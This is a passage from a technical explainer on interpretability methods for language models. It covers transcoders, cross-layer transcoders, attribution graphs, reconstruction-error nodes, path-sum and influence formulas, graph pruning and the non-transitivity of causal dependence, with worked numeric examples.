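eⱼ · y ≈ eⱼ · (Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b) = Σᵢ fᵢ(eⱼ · vᵢ) + eⱼ · b

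Each earlier feature therefore contributes

Aⱼᵢ = fᵢ(eⱼ · vᵢ)

Only the coefficient fᵢ depends on the input, because the encoder–decoder product eⱼ · vᵢ is fixed. With transcoders at every MLP, an influence that passes through an intermediate MLP passes through that MLP's features, so this product applies to each step of an indirect effect as well as to direct effects.

Attention adds one more factor. With the attention weight aₜₛ and the matrix M from before, usually called the head's output-value (OV) matrix, a feature i at position s contributes

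Aⱼᵢ(t, s) = fᵢ aₜₛ (eⱼ · Mvᵢ)

to feature j at position t. The product in brackets is again fixed by the weights, while fᵢ and aₜₛ come from the input. Dunefsky and colleagues treat the attention weights as given, so the formula covers what a head copies from s but not why it attends there. They also treat normalisation as multiplication by a constant, which they estimate from the vector's length before and after the normalisation step.

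They tested the formula with "blind" case studies on GPT-2 Small, in which they tried to work out what a feature responds to without reading any text that activates it. For one feature in layer 8, they computed which earlier features contributed to it at a position where it was active. They worked out what the earliest of these features respond to by comparing the features' encoder vectors with the token embeddings. The contributing features at the same position responded to semicolons. Attention carried other contributions from a year one token earlier, a surname two tokens earlier and an opening bracket six tokens earlier. They guessed that the layer 8 feature responds to semicolons in citations, and the text turned out to contain "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

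The fixed part of the attention formula was also informative without any input. GPT-2 Small can complete "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year, and earlier research had found the MLP in layer 10 important for this. Dunefsky and colleagues calculated eⱼ · Mvᵢ for one attention head in layer 9 and looked for the features in the first MLP with the largest values for the relevant layer 10 features. The tokens that these features respond to most included two-digit numbers, which make up only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens.

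There is little sign that the transcoder's simpler formula comes with a worse approximation than an SAE gives. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, and measured how much the model's loss rose when they replaced one MLP's output with the output of a transcoder or SAE. With the same number of active features, transcoders did as well as SAEs or better. However, the researchers chose the learning rate for the transcoders and used it for the SAEs too, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage. The features were about equally interpretable. In a blind rating of 50 features of each kind, the rater could interpret 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

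### Cross-layer transcoders

The transcoders of Dunefsky and colleagues each cover one MLP. Ameisen and colleagues instead use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which they train on all the MLPs of a model at once. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later layer. If we leave out constants, the coefficients at layer l are

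f⁽ˡ⁾ = JumpReLU(E⁽ˡ⁾x⁽ˡ⁾)

and the predicted MLP output at layer l is

ŷ⁽ˡ⁾ = Σₖ Dₖₗ f⁽ᵏ⁾, with k running from 1 to l

where the columns of Dₖₗ are the decoder vectors with which the features of layer k write to layer l. The training loss is

L = Σₗ ‖ŷ⁽ˡ⁾ − y⁽ˡ⁾‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c‖vᵢ‖fᵢ)

Here y⁽ˡ⁾ is the true MLP output, vᵢ contains all of feature i's decoder vectors joined end to end, and λ and c are constants. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the second term penalises the number of active features more than the strength of their activations.

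Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on an 18-layer research model. Their largest CLT for the research model has 10 million features, of which an average of 88 are active on each token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Their largest for Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token, and an error of 21.7%.

The most demanding test of a CLT is to remove the MLPs and run the model with ŷ⁽ˡ⁾ in place of y⁽ˡ⁾ at every layer. Ameisen and colleagues call the result the replacement model. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's about 50% of the time. They used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easiest cases. CLTs did better than a set of ordinary transcoders with the same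 total number of features.

Small errors add up in this test because each layer's output is slightly wrong. The next layer's features then receive activations unlike those the CLT was trained on, so their output is even less accurate. A replacement model whose predictions differ from the original's on half of these tokens is not good enough to explain an arbitrary prediction.

### The local replacement model

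For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues build a separate substitute for each prompt. They call it the local replacement model and construct it as follows:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations, its attention weights and the denominators by which its normalisation steps divide.
2. Replace each MLP with the CLT's prediction ŷ⁽ˡ⁾.
3. Add the reconstruction error ε⁽ˡ⁾ = y⁽ˡ⁾ − ŷ⁽ˡ⁾ to each prediction as a constant vector.
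4. Keep the attention weights and the denominators at their recorded values, whatever happens to the activations.

Step 3 corrects the output of every MLP, so on this prompt the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and output as the original. Because this match is guaranteed, it can't be used to judge the quality of the CLT. If no feature were active, ŷ⁽ˡ⁾ would be zero and the errors would equal the whole MLP output, but the match would still be exact.

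Step 4 removes the remaining nonlinearities between features. An attention layer with fixed weights multiplies each vector by fixed matrices and adds up the results, and normalisation with a fixed denominator only rescales each vector. The only nonlinear steps left are the activation functions that turn encoder scores into coefficients.

### The edges of an attribution graph

An attribution graph for a prompt has a node for each active feature at each position, each token's embedding, each MLP's reconstruction error and each of the most likely output tokens. The edge from feature i to feature j is

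Aⱼᵢ = fᵢ Σₗ eⱼ · J̄ₗvᵢ⁽ˡ⁾

where l runs over the layers that feature i writes to before feature j reads. J̄ₗ is the Jacobian from the residual stream where vᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ enters it to the point where feature j reads, computed with the MLP outputs, attention weights and denominators held constant. Software does this with a "stop-gradient" instruction, which tells the backward pass to treat a quantity as a constant.

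This is the encoder–Jacobian–decoder product again, multiplied by the coefficient, but J̄ₗ contains no MLP derivatives. It sums all routes that pass only through the residual stream and attention heads, and each head on a route multiplies the vector by its attention weight and OV matrix. An influence that passes through an MLP appears as a chain of edges through other features, and researchers combine these chains by summing over paths.

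A feature in an ordinary transcoder writes to only one layer, so the sum over l has a single term. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this simpler formula for Gemma-3-4B, which takes both images and text.

For an edge from a token embedding or an error node, the embedding or error vector replaces fᵢvᵢ⁽ˡ⁾. Error nodes have no incoming edges, because the method does not explain where the errors come from. For an edge to an output token, the target vector is the token's column of the unembedding matrix. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) subtract the average column from this vector, so that the edge measures how much a node raises the token's logit relative to the average logit.

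The incoming edges of a feature add up to its encoder score, apart from a constant:

pⱼ = Σᵢ Aⱼᵢ + βⱼ

The sum now runs over source nodes of every type. This works because the residual stream that feature j takes as input is a sum of embeddings, decoder vectors, errors and constants, after fixed linear maps have been applied to them. Each embedding, active feature and error has its own edge, and βⱼ is the total contribution of the constants in the encoders, decoders and other layers.

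Suppose feature j has only three incoming edges:

| Source | Calculation | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A, at the same position | coefficient 2 × virtual weight 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Feature B, at an earlier position | coefficient 3 × attention weight 0.5 × product 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Reconstruction error of an earlier MLP | eⱼ · ε | −0.3 |

The edges add up to 1.5. If βⱼ is −0.5, the encoder score is 1.0. With a JumpReLU threshold of 0.8, the feature is active and its coefficient is also 1.0.

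If we now set feature B to zero and hold feature A fixed, the score falls by exactly 0.6, to 0.4. That is below the threshold, so the coefficient falls from 1.0 to 0. The edges therefore add up to the score, not the coefficient. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image-generating diffusion models, gives another reason to use the score, which is that the sum stays informative when the feature is inactive. With B removed, the edges would still show that A raises the score towards the threshold and the error lowers it.

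Each target feature needs its own backward pass, so a 100-token prompt with 88 active features per token would need 8,800 passes. Hanna and Ameisen limit the calculation to the 7,500 features with the most influence on the output. With this limit, computing a graph takes seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

In one example, the 14-billion-parameter model continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because the word it is about to produce is "accountant". In the graph, features for "accountant" have edges to features that promote "an", which in turn have edges to the output token.

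### What the edges leave out

With attention weights and denominators fixed at their recorded values, each edge is the exact direct effect of one node on another within the local replacement model. The score in this model is a linear function of its sources, so the prediction is equally accurate for halving a feature, removing it or doubling it, whereas the error of a gradient estimate in the original model grows with the size of the intervention.

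The original model's attention weights and denominators can change, so the graph misses any effect that works by changing them. Ameisen and colleagues show a likely example in their graph for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each have edges to features that promote the matching letter, but "National" has very little influence on the output. They attribute this to "National" mostly affecting where the heads attend.

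Even with attention held fixed, the original MLPs may respond to a change differently from the CLT. The CLT is trained to predict the MLPs' outputs on ordinary text, but it can compute them in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere. They therefore treat a graph as a set of hypotheses and test them by perturbing features in the original model.

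### Scoring a graph

A local replacement model's output always matches the original model's, so comparing the two doesn't show how much of a graph the features account for. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores based on the absolute sizes of the edges.

The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output we can trace back to the prompt's tokens rather than to errors. It is the probability that a random walk backward from the output ends at a token embedding. At each step, we choose an incoming edge with probability proportional to its absolute size and move to its source, stopping when we reach a token embedding or an error node.

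If feature j in the example were the output, we would move to A with probability 4/7, to B with probability 2/7 and to the error with probability 1/7. Suppose the walk from A ends at a token embedding 80% of the time and the walk from B 50% of the time. The replacement score is then

4/7 × 0.8 + 2/7 × 0.5 = 0.6

The completeness score penalizes errors less because it counts only those that feed directly into each node. It is the share of a node's input that does not come directly from an error, averaged over nodes, weighted by their influence on the output. For feature j alone, this share is 6/7, or about 0.86.

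Neither score measures whether the mechanism is right. A CLT that computes the correct MLP outputs from the wrong inputs would have small errors and could score well on both. Taking absolute values also means two large edges of opposite sign count as a lot of influence, even if they cancel.

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) provides open-source software for training CLTs. It reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for CLTs trained on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These CLTs explained about 70–80% of the variance in the MLP outputs. The Llama CLT has 65,536 features in each of 16 layers and took 17 hours to train on eight H100 processors.

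The replacement score of 0.8 is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 50%. The 50% is how often the model still predicts the same token with all errors left out, whereas a replacement score is calculated from a graph that includes the errors and reproduces the output by construction. Replacement scores also vary with the prompt. Draye and colleagues' example graph, for GPT-2's completion of 'The opposite of "large" is', scores 0.77, but the prompt is a short and very common kind of phrase. They tried training CLTs directly for a high replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy, so their software still minimises reconstruction error.

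*Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a library that lets researchers use existing dictionaries instead of training their own. The library builds and displays the graphs and performs interventions. Its developers have tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. According to a 2026 update from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, the library now also supports TopK transcoders. With these transcoders, the edges still add up to the encoder scores, but the problem that Li found with TopK SAEs should return, because whether a feature is active also depends on its competitors' scores, and no edge represents this competition.

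### One layer or many

The edge formula works for both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), so the choice between them depends on the graphs they produce. The main advantage of CLTs is that their paths have fewer steps. On an analogy about capital cities, the average path from the tokens to the output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path in the per-layer graph made up entirely of features for Copenhagen. In the CLT graph, features in layer 1 replaced the whole path.

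Such repetition may be common because, in many models, the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer. Normalisation divides by this norm, so a vector written by an early layer gradually loses its effect unless later layers amplify it. Per-layer transcoders need new features for every amplification, whereas a single CLT feature can write to all the layers involved. Long chains are also fragile, because if the dictionary at one layer lacks the relevant feature, an error node takes its place and the chain can't be traced past it.

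This may explain a second difference, in replacement scores. On a prompt that the model completes with "telephone", the CLT graph scored 0.61 and the per-layer graph 0.37, although their completeness scores were nearly the same (0.80 and 0.78). Small losses at each step have little effect on completeness but add up over a long path. These figures are for single prompts, but CLTs also had higher average scores on Ameisen and colleagues' set of 260 prompts.

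The shorter graph is not necessarily more accurate. If the original model amplifies a signal layer by layer, a CLT feature that writes to all those layers at once describes a different mechanism.

With the same number of features, a CLT also has about L/2 times as many decoder parameters as a set of per-layer transcoders, where L is the number of layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT on one H100 would take about 210 hours for Gemma 2 2B with 2 million features, and about 3,844 hours for the 9B model with 5 million. They found that CLTs were still at least as good as per-layer transcoders for the same amount of training compute, because they need fewer features to reach the same quality. Hanna and Ameisen chose per-layer transcoders with 163,840 features each for their Qwen-3 graphs.

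### Training for fewer connections

Neither kind of transcoder limits how many earlier features a later one depends on. A feature can have thousands of small virtual weights, many of them interference. A sparsely-connected CLT deals with this during training by deciding which virtual weights the features may use. If V is the matrix of virtual weights from an earlier dictionary to a later one, the later encoder scores become

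p = Σ (B ⊙ V)f + c

where the sum runs over the earlier dictionaries and c is a constant vector. B is a matrix of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. A zero in B cuts a connection for every input. Training adjusts B along with the dictionaries, and a penalty on the number of ones encourages it to cut connections that do little for the reconstruction.

This pushes training toward removing interference, such as the virtual weight from the Python indentation feature to the French recipe feature, because keeping the connection now raises the loss and has no benefit. The penalty in Jacobian SAEs shrinks weak connections but doesn't make them exactly zero, so a researcher still has to choose a cutoff below which to ignore them.

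Each feature now receives its input from the features it is connected to, not from the model's true activations, and the reconstruction errors are left out. Errors in early layers therefore spread to later ones, as in the full replacement model. To keep training stable, the same dictionaries also run on the true activations as usual, and the loss covers both runs. The attention weights still come from the original model, so the method doesn't explain them either.

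Experiments with this design are at an early stage. On Pythia-70M, reconstruction got worse as the number of connections fell. Many features were never active, although this also happened in ordinary dictionaries trained the same way. In one run, the typical feature had only about 100 connections, which was still too many for a person to follow easily. This is partly because dictionaries divide information differently, so a later feature that responds to animals may need separate connections to features for elephants, lizards and cats. Memory is another obstacle, because B is as large as the full matrix of virtual weights, and a model needs a separate B for every pair of layers.

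## How are single steps combined into an indirect effect?

Each virtual weight or graph edge connects two features. To estimate how an early feature affects a distant one, a researcher can multiply the weights along each path between them and sum the results, or differentiate through all the layers. Multiplying shows which intermediate features are involved, but the total is wrong if the dictionaries in between leave something out.

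### Chaining through a middle dictionary

Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the residual stream at three layers, each with its own SAE. J₁ is the Jacobian from x₁ to x₂, and J₂ is the Jacobian from x₂ to x₃. Direct attribution from the first layer's coefficients to the third layer's encoder scores is

E₃J₂J₁D₁

This uses the first SAE's decoder and the third SAE's encoder, but nothing from the second SAE.

To build the same effect from single steps, we start with the virtual weights from the first layer to the second, E₂J₁D₁, and from the second to the third, E₃J₂D₂. The first set predicts changes in the middle encoder scores, while the second set applies to changes in the middle coefficients. If the same features stay active, the coefficient of an active feature changes by as much as its score, and the coefficient of an inactive feature stays at zero. We can express this with a diagonal matrix M₂ that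 has a 1 for each active feature and a 0 for each inactive one. The chained estimate is then

(E₃J₂D₂) M₂ (E₂J₁D₁) = E₃J₂ (D₂M₂E₂) J₁D₁

It differs from direct attribution only by the matrix D₂M₂E₂, which describes how the middle SAE's reconstruction responds to a small change in x₂. Subtracting one estimate from the other gives

E₃J₂ (I − D₂M₂E₂) J₁D₁

The matrix I − D₂M₂E₂ describes how the middle reconstruction error ε responds to the same change. The chain therefore omits the part of the effect that passes through ε.

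Suppose adding one unit of an early feature changes x₂ by J₁v = (1, 0.5). The middle SAE has one active feature, whose encoder and decoder vectors are both (1, 0), so the SAE passes on only the first coordinate of this change. J₂ is the identity, and the later feature's encoder vector is (0.6, 0.8).

| Route | Change that reaches x₃ | Effect on the later encoder score |
|---|---|---|
| Through the middle feature (the chain) | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
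| Through the middle reconstruction error | (0, 0.5) | 0.4 |
| Both (direct attribution) | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 |

Even when the SAE reconstructs x₂ well, changes in its error ε can account for much of an early feature's effect. If x₂ is (10, 0.5) and the SAE reconstructs it as (10, 0), then ε is (0, 0.5), which makes up only 0.25% of the squared length of x₂. If the early feature's coefficient is 1, removing the feature changes x₂ to (9, 0). The error falls to zero, and this accounts for 40% of the effect on the later score.

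A more general reason to expect losses is that the rank of D₂M₂E₂ is at most the number of active features. In the public SAEs for Pythia-70M, this number is 16, while the residual stream has 512 dimensions. An SAE can reconstruct most activations well because it uses different features for different inputs. On any one input, however, the chain can pass on changes in at most 16 directions, and the change caused by an earlier feature need not lie in any of them. Each further dictionary adds another restriction of this kind. If every dictionary preserved 60% of the effect, a chain through four of them would preserve 13%.

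### A test across two blocks

Li tested several chains on Pythia-70M, intervening on features at layer 3 and predicting the coefficients at layer 5. The chains differ in what they pass on at layer 4. Some pass on coefficients predicted by the standard graph, which keeps the old active set, or by the margin graph, which selects a new one. Others skip the layer 4 SAE and pass on the change in the activation itself. As before, predicting no change gives an error of 1.

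| Passed on at layer 4 | Median relative coefficient error at layer 5 |
|---|---|
| Standard graph's coefficients, decoded | 0.884 |
| Margin graph's coefficients, decoded | 0.999 |
| Exact new coefficients, decoded | 0.996 |
| Activation change predicted by derivatives | 0.053 |
| Exact activation change | 0.029 |

The first three chains are nearly useless. Better coefficients don't help, because even the exact ones leave out the change in ε at layer 4. Li proves that a decoded chain's predicted scores differ from those of the fourth method by

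E₃J₂ (Δx₂ − D₂Δf₂)

if the first block is affine along the intervention. Here Δx₂ is the change in the middle activation and Δf₂ is the change in the middle coefficients that the chain uses. When these coefficients are exact, the expression in brackets is the change in ε. This is the same problem that made exact coefficients predict the model's output so badly when Li patched them in with the old ε.

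The fourth method takes a single derivative through both blocks, J₂J₁, and selects features only at layer 5. Its error is slightly larger than the fifth method's because it also approximates the first block. Li recommends this method, which keeps the prediction in the residual stream until the last layer. However, it does not show which features at layer 4 carried the effect.

The chain behind the 0.884 figure keeps the old active set at layer 5 as well as at layer 4, and keeping the old set causes large errors even over a single block. The other four chains select again at layer 5. Li did not test a chain that keeps the old set at layer 4 and selects again at layer 5, so we can't tell how much of the 0.884 comes from the layer 4 dictionary. The test also covers only one model, with TopK SAEs.

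### Keeping the error in the graph

One way to recover the missing effect is to treat ε as another node. Marks and colleagues do this in their sparse feature circuits, where each SAE contributes a node for every feature and one for its reconstruction error. An error node has incoming edges because earlier features can change ε, and outgoing edges because later layers read it. In the example, the path through the feature contributes 0.6 and the path through the error contributes 0.4, for a total of 1.0. The total always matches direct attribution, because

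D₂M₂E₂ + (I − D₂M₂E₂) = I

Even a poor SAE loses none of the estimated effect, but more of the effect passes through error nodes, which nobody knows how to interpret. Marks and colleagues noticed that circuits built from better SAEs generally attributed a smaller share of the total effect to error nodes, and they suggest using this share to measure an SAE's quality.

In the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graphs don't show how changing an earlier feature would change an error.

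An attribution graph still loses less than a chain of residual-stream SAEs does, because transcoders replace only the MLPs. Suppose an MLP with derivative B lies between two features, and leave aside attention and normalisation. Direct attribution uses I + B. If D, M and E now belong to the transcoder for this MLP, an attribution graph uses I + DME, so the gap is

e (B − DME) v

where v is the earlier decoder vector and e the later encoder vector. The direct effect e · v is the same in both. A chain of residual-stream SAEs can lose even that, because it has to pass the whole activation through the features.

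### Pass-through gradients

Marks and colleagues estimate each node's effect on the output measure m with gradients that pass through several SAEs. Without a correction, the way they add SAEs to the model would give these gradients the same gap as the chain.

At each SAE, Marks and colleagues replace the activation x with x̂ + ε, where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction and ε is the error, x − x̂. The activation's value stays the same, but the software can now differentiate with respect to the SAE's coefficients. If it also differentiated through ε, every coefficient would get a gradient of zero, because changing a coefficient changes x̂ and ε by opposite amounts and leaves their sum the same. They therefore treat ε as a constant.

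This gives the correct gradients for that SAE's features but causes an error in earlier layers. With ε constant, the gradient can reach those layers only through x̂, which multiplies it by D₂M₂E₂. In the example, the gradient of the later score with respect to x₂ is (0.6, 0.8). Passing back through the SAE reduces it to (0.6, 0), so the estimate for the early feature is 0.6, the same as the chain's.

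A pass-through gradient corrects this by copying the gradient from the SAE's output to its input, as though the SAE were not there. The early feature then receives the full gradient (0.6, 0.8), and its estimated effect is (0.6, 0.8) · (1, 0.5) = 1.0.

With this correction, each node's gradient is a direct attribution. A bad SAE in a later layer cannot change the estimated effect of an earlier feature, but it changes how the circuit divides that effect among the nodes in between. We could get the same gradients by running the unmodified model and projecting the gradient with respect to x onto each feature's decoder vector. Marks and colleagues mention this method but do not use it.

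### Edges in a sparse feature circuit

The edges of a sparse feature circuit also measure effects on the output. Let u be an earlier node, d a later node, and u′ the value of u on the other input, such as "The teachers" instead of "The teacher". If there are no other nodes between u and d, the weight of the edge is

(∂m/∂d) (∂d/∂u) (u′ − u)

The last factor is the change in u. Multiplying it by the middle factor gives the change in d, and multiplying that by the first factor gives the change in m. The product estimates how m would change if d took the value it would have with u patched, while every other node that u affects directly received the old value of u.

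An edge in an attribution graph, by contrast, measures one feature's contribution to another's encoder score, regardless of the second feature's later effects. If u contributes strongly to d but d has no effect on m, the edge from u to d has a large weight in an attribution graph and zero weight in a sparse feature circuit.

The formula works for an edge from the residual stream to an attention or MLP layer, or from one of those layers back to the stream. It would count some effects twice for an edge between the residual streams of neighbouring layers. The derivative ∂d/∂u then includes effects that pass through the attention and MLP nodes in between, and these already have their own edges. Marks and colleagues subtract those effects:

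(∂m/∂d) [∂d/∂u − Σₕ (∂d/∂h)(∂h/∂u)] (u′ − u)

where h runs over the nodes in between, including error nodes.

We can check this with the earlier example of a block with one neuron. When the neuron was on, the virtual weight from feature i to feature j was 1.5. The weights from i to the neuron and from the neuron to j were both 1. If we gave the direct edge from i to j the full weight of 1.5 and then added the path through the neuron, we would get 2.5. Subtracting 1 × 1 from 1.5 leaves 0.5 for the direct edge, and the two routes add up to 1.5 again.

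The subtraction works for the Pythia models because their attention and MLP layers read the residual stream in parallel, so attention does not affect the MLP in the same layer. In GPT-2, the MLP reads the stream after attention has written to it, so with ordinary derivatives the formula would twice subtract the path through both, once for the attention node and once for the MLP node. To avoid this, ∂d/∂h would have to exclude effects that pass through other nodes in the sum.

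Error nodes require another adjustment because ε is a vector. Computing an earlier feature's effect on each of ε's 512 coordinates would take 512 backward passes. But the edge weight depends only on the coordinates' combined effect on m, so Marks and colleagues use two passes. The first computes g, the gradient of m with respect to ε. The second holds g constant and differentiates the single number g · ε with respect to the earlier nodes. In the three-layer example, with the later encoder score as m, g is (0.6, 0.8). The early feature changes ε by (0, 0.5), so the edge weight is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

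If a circuit keeps all its nodes and uses ordinary gradients, the effects along a feature's outgoing edges add up to the feature's estimated effect on m. In practice, researchers discard nodes and edges with small effects, so the sum leaves out part of the total.

### Adding up all the paths

A graph with many layers has too many paths to list. If each layer has 16 active features and edges connect only neighbouring layers, then 16⁴ = 65,536 paths connect two features with four layers between them. Matrix multiplication can sum over these paths without listing them.

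Let W contain the virtual weights between all the nodes in a graph, with targets as rows and sources as columns. Each weight covers only the direct connection, so that no route counts twice. The effect of node i on node j through exactly one other node is

(W²)ⱼᵢ = Σₖ WⱼₖWₖᵢ

Likewise, W³ covers paths with two nodes in between, and so on. The total effect over all paths is

T = W + W² + W³ + …

Influence runs only forward through the model, so no path can return to a node it has already visited. The longest path has a finite length, and every higher power of W is zero. If we multiply I + T by I − W, all the powers of W cancel:

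(I − W)(I + W + W² + …) = I

This gives

T = (I − W)⁻¹ − I

The formula is exact if every node responds linearly. A feature does so only while it stays active, so the estimate for a path can be wrong even if each of its edges is exact. In the earlier example of an attribution graph, removing feature B lowered feature j's encoder score by 0.6, but that switched j off, so its coefficient fell by 1.0. If j has a virtual weight of 0.5 to a third feature, the path estimate for the drop in the third feature's score is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, but the actual drop is 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5.

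### Influence scores hide cancellation

To decide which nodes to keep in an attribution graph, Ameisen and colleagues use the same sum with different numbers. They can't simply multiply the edges along a path, because each edge already includes its source's coefficient. If feature i affects feature n and n affects j, the product of the two edges is

(fᵢWₙᵢ)(fₙWⱼₙ)

which has an extra factor of fₙ. They instead convert each edge into a share of its target's input, using absolute values:

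Āⱼᵢ = |Aⱼᵢ| / Σₖ |Aⱼₖ|

The influence of every node on every other node is then

B = (I − Ā)⁻¹ − I

The shares for each target add up to 1, so we can read Bⱼᵢ as the probability that a random walk backward from j passes through i. The same kind of walk defines the replacement score. Stopping the sum at a given power of Ā gives the influence of paths up to that length, which is how Ameisen and colleagues compared path lengths in their two kinds of transcoder graph.

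Taking absolute values removes the difference between paths that support each other and paths that cancel. Consider a graph with four nodes, S, P, Q and T. S affects P and Q, and both of these affect T. The weights from S to P, from S to Q and from P to T are all 1, and S has a coefficient of 1. P and Q have no other inputs, so their coefficients are also 1. We can vary the weight from Q to T:

| Weight from Q to T | Total effect of S on T | Influence score of S on T |
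|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 |

In the last row, removing S would not change T, but S still gets the highest possible score because P and Q each provide half of T's input by absolute size, and both get all of their input from S. The score is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.

Ameisen and colleagues also mention setting negative edges to zero instead of taking absolute values. If the weight from Q to T is −1, this removes Q's influence but leaves S with a score of 1 through P, so it doesn't reveal the cancellation either.

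There are good reasons to ignore signs when pruning. If we removed S because its total effect is zero, the graph would no longer show where P and Q come from, even though removing P or Q alone would change T. Dividing by the signed total would also be unstable, because a feature with inputs of 5 and −4.9 would have shares of 50 and −49. The influence score is useful for deciding which nodes to look at, but we should not read it as the size or direction of an intervention's effect, which the signed sum T estimates better.

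Sparse feature circuits keep the signs of effects, but the effects can still cancel when Marks and colleagues average them for each node and edge over many examples. For examples that do not share a template, they first sum the effects across token positions. An edge that raises the metric m in half of the examples and lowers it equally in the other half has an average effect of zero, so it disappears from the circuit even if it matters in every example.

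### Pruning a graph

To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues score each node by its influence on the output tokens, weighted by each token's probability. They keep the highest-scoring nodes that together account for 80% of the total. They then recompute the scores and multiply each remaining edge's share by the score of its target. By default, they keep the edges that account for 98% of the sum of these products. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

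They chose these thresholds by hand. A graph for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA" shows what happens with other choices for the nodes:

| Share of total node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score here counts pruned nodes as errors. Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it much easier to read but more than doubles the unexplained share, from 0.13 to 0.30.

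Keeping 80% of the total influence can preserve less than 80% of the effect on the output. If the only route to the output runs through P and then Q, each node has a score of 1 and the total is 2. A threshold of 50% would keep only one of them, which breaks the route.

### Why causal dependence need not be transitive

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that in neural networks, A often does not affect C even when A affects B and B affects C, so reading a graph one edge at a time can suggest indirect effects that do not exist. The paper illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder, and would not have survived without ducking. But the boulder did not save the hiker's life, because the hiker would also have survived if there had been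 no boulder.

We can describe the example as a graph with two paths from the boulder to the hiker's survival. The direct path has an effect of −1. The other path, in which the boulder makes the hiker duck, has an effect of +1. The total is zero, as it was for S and T when the weight from Q to T was −1. Each step is a real effect, but someone who followed only the path through ducking would conclude that the boulder helped the hiker survive.

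Transitivity can also fail when there is only one path. Suppose B has a coefficient of 3, which falls to 2 when we remove A, and C is 1 − ReLU(1 − B). Removing B lowers C from 1 to 0, so C depends on B. But removing A only lowers B to 2, which leaves C at 1 because C is constant when B is above 1.

Mueller discusses computer scientist Joseph Halpern's conditions for dependence to be transitive. Dependence is transitive, for example, if changing A can give B any of its possible values and every path from A to C passes through B. Neither condition is likely to hold for an individual feature in a transformer. Many earlier features affect B together, so A alone can usually produce only some of B's values. Many paths from A to C also avoid B, including the direct route through the residual stream.

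Mueller suggests that dependence would be transitive if B were the entire residual vector, since all the information passes through it. This seems too optimistic for the effects of a single feature. All the information does pass through the residual stream if we include every token position, but C may not respond to the part of the vector that A changes. For example, if A changes the vector only along (1, 0) and C responds only to changes along (0, 1), the vector depends on A and C depends on the vector, but C does not depend on A.

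The signed path sum still accounts for this, because it includes every path and can come to zero. Following one path and ignoring the rest can mislead, as can assuming that a feature matters for the output because it affects another feature that does.

Non-transitivity also means that if we keep only nodes with a large effect on the output, we may lose the ones that explain how an important feature arises. Mueller gives an example from the circuits that Marks and colleagues found in Pythia-70M. The model continues a numbered list "1, 2, 3" with "4", partly because of an attention feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence. This feature had no incoming edges in the original circuit, so the circuit did not show how the model computes it.

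Mueller repeated the analysis with the activation of this feature, instead of the output, as the target. The new circuit contained a chain from features for specific numbers in layer 0 to features for sequences of numbers in layer 1, and then to features for increasing sequences in layer 2. Another chain led from features for all commas to features for commas in lists of numbers. The results also suggested that the layer 3 feature responds mainly to sequences of numbers, and less to other kinds of sequence.

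In this example, the earlier features may have had no effect on the output, or an effect too small to pass the original threshold. Either way, a researcher who wants to know where a feature comes from has to treat that feature as a target in its own right. Doing this for every feature would make the graph too large to understand and would add some features of little interest. Mueller's circuit also included features that respond to numbers inside citations, probably because the examples contained many such numbers. To filter out such features, Mueller recommends building circuits from more varied text and testing them on examples that differ from that text in controlled ways.

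## How well do indirect-effect estimates match interventions on the whole model?

Researchers test indirect-effect estimates on whole models in three ways. Published accuracy figures often come from different tests, so it helps to give each one a name:

| Test | What the researcher changes | What the researcher compares |
|---|---|---|
| Single-effect test | One feature | The estimated and exact changes in the output |
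| Pairwise test | One earlier feature | Its predicted influence on each later feature and the measured change in that feature |
| Circuit test | Everything outside a chosen set of features | The output of the reduced model and the output of the full model |

The single-effect test checks the size and sign of each estimate. Pairwise tests usually check only whether the pairs with high predicted influence also show large changes. The circuit test uses the estimates to select which features to keep, then measures how well those features work together.

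### Effects of single features on the output

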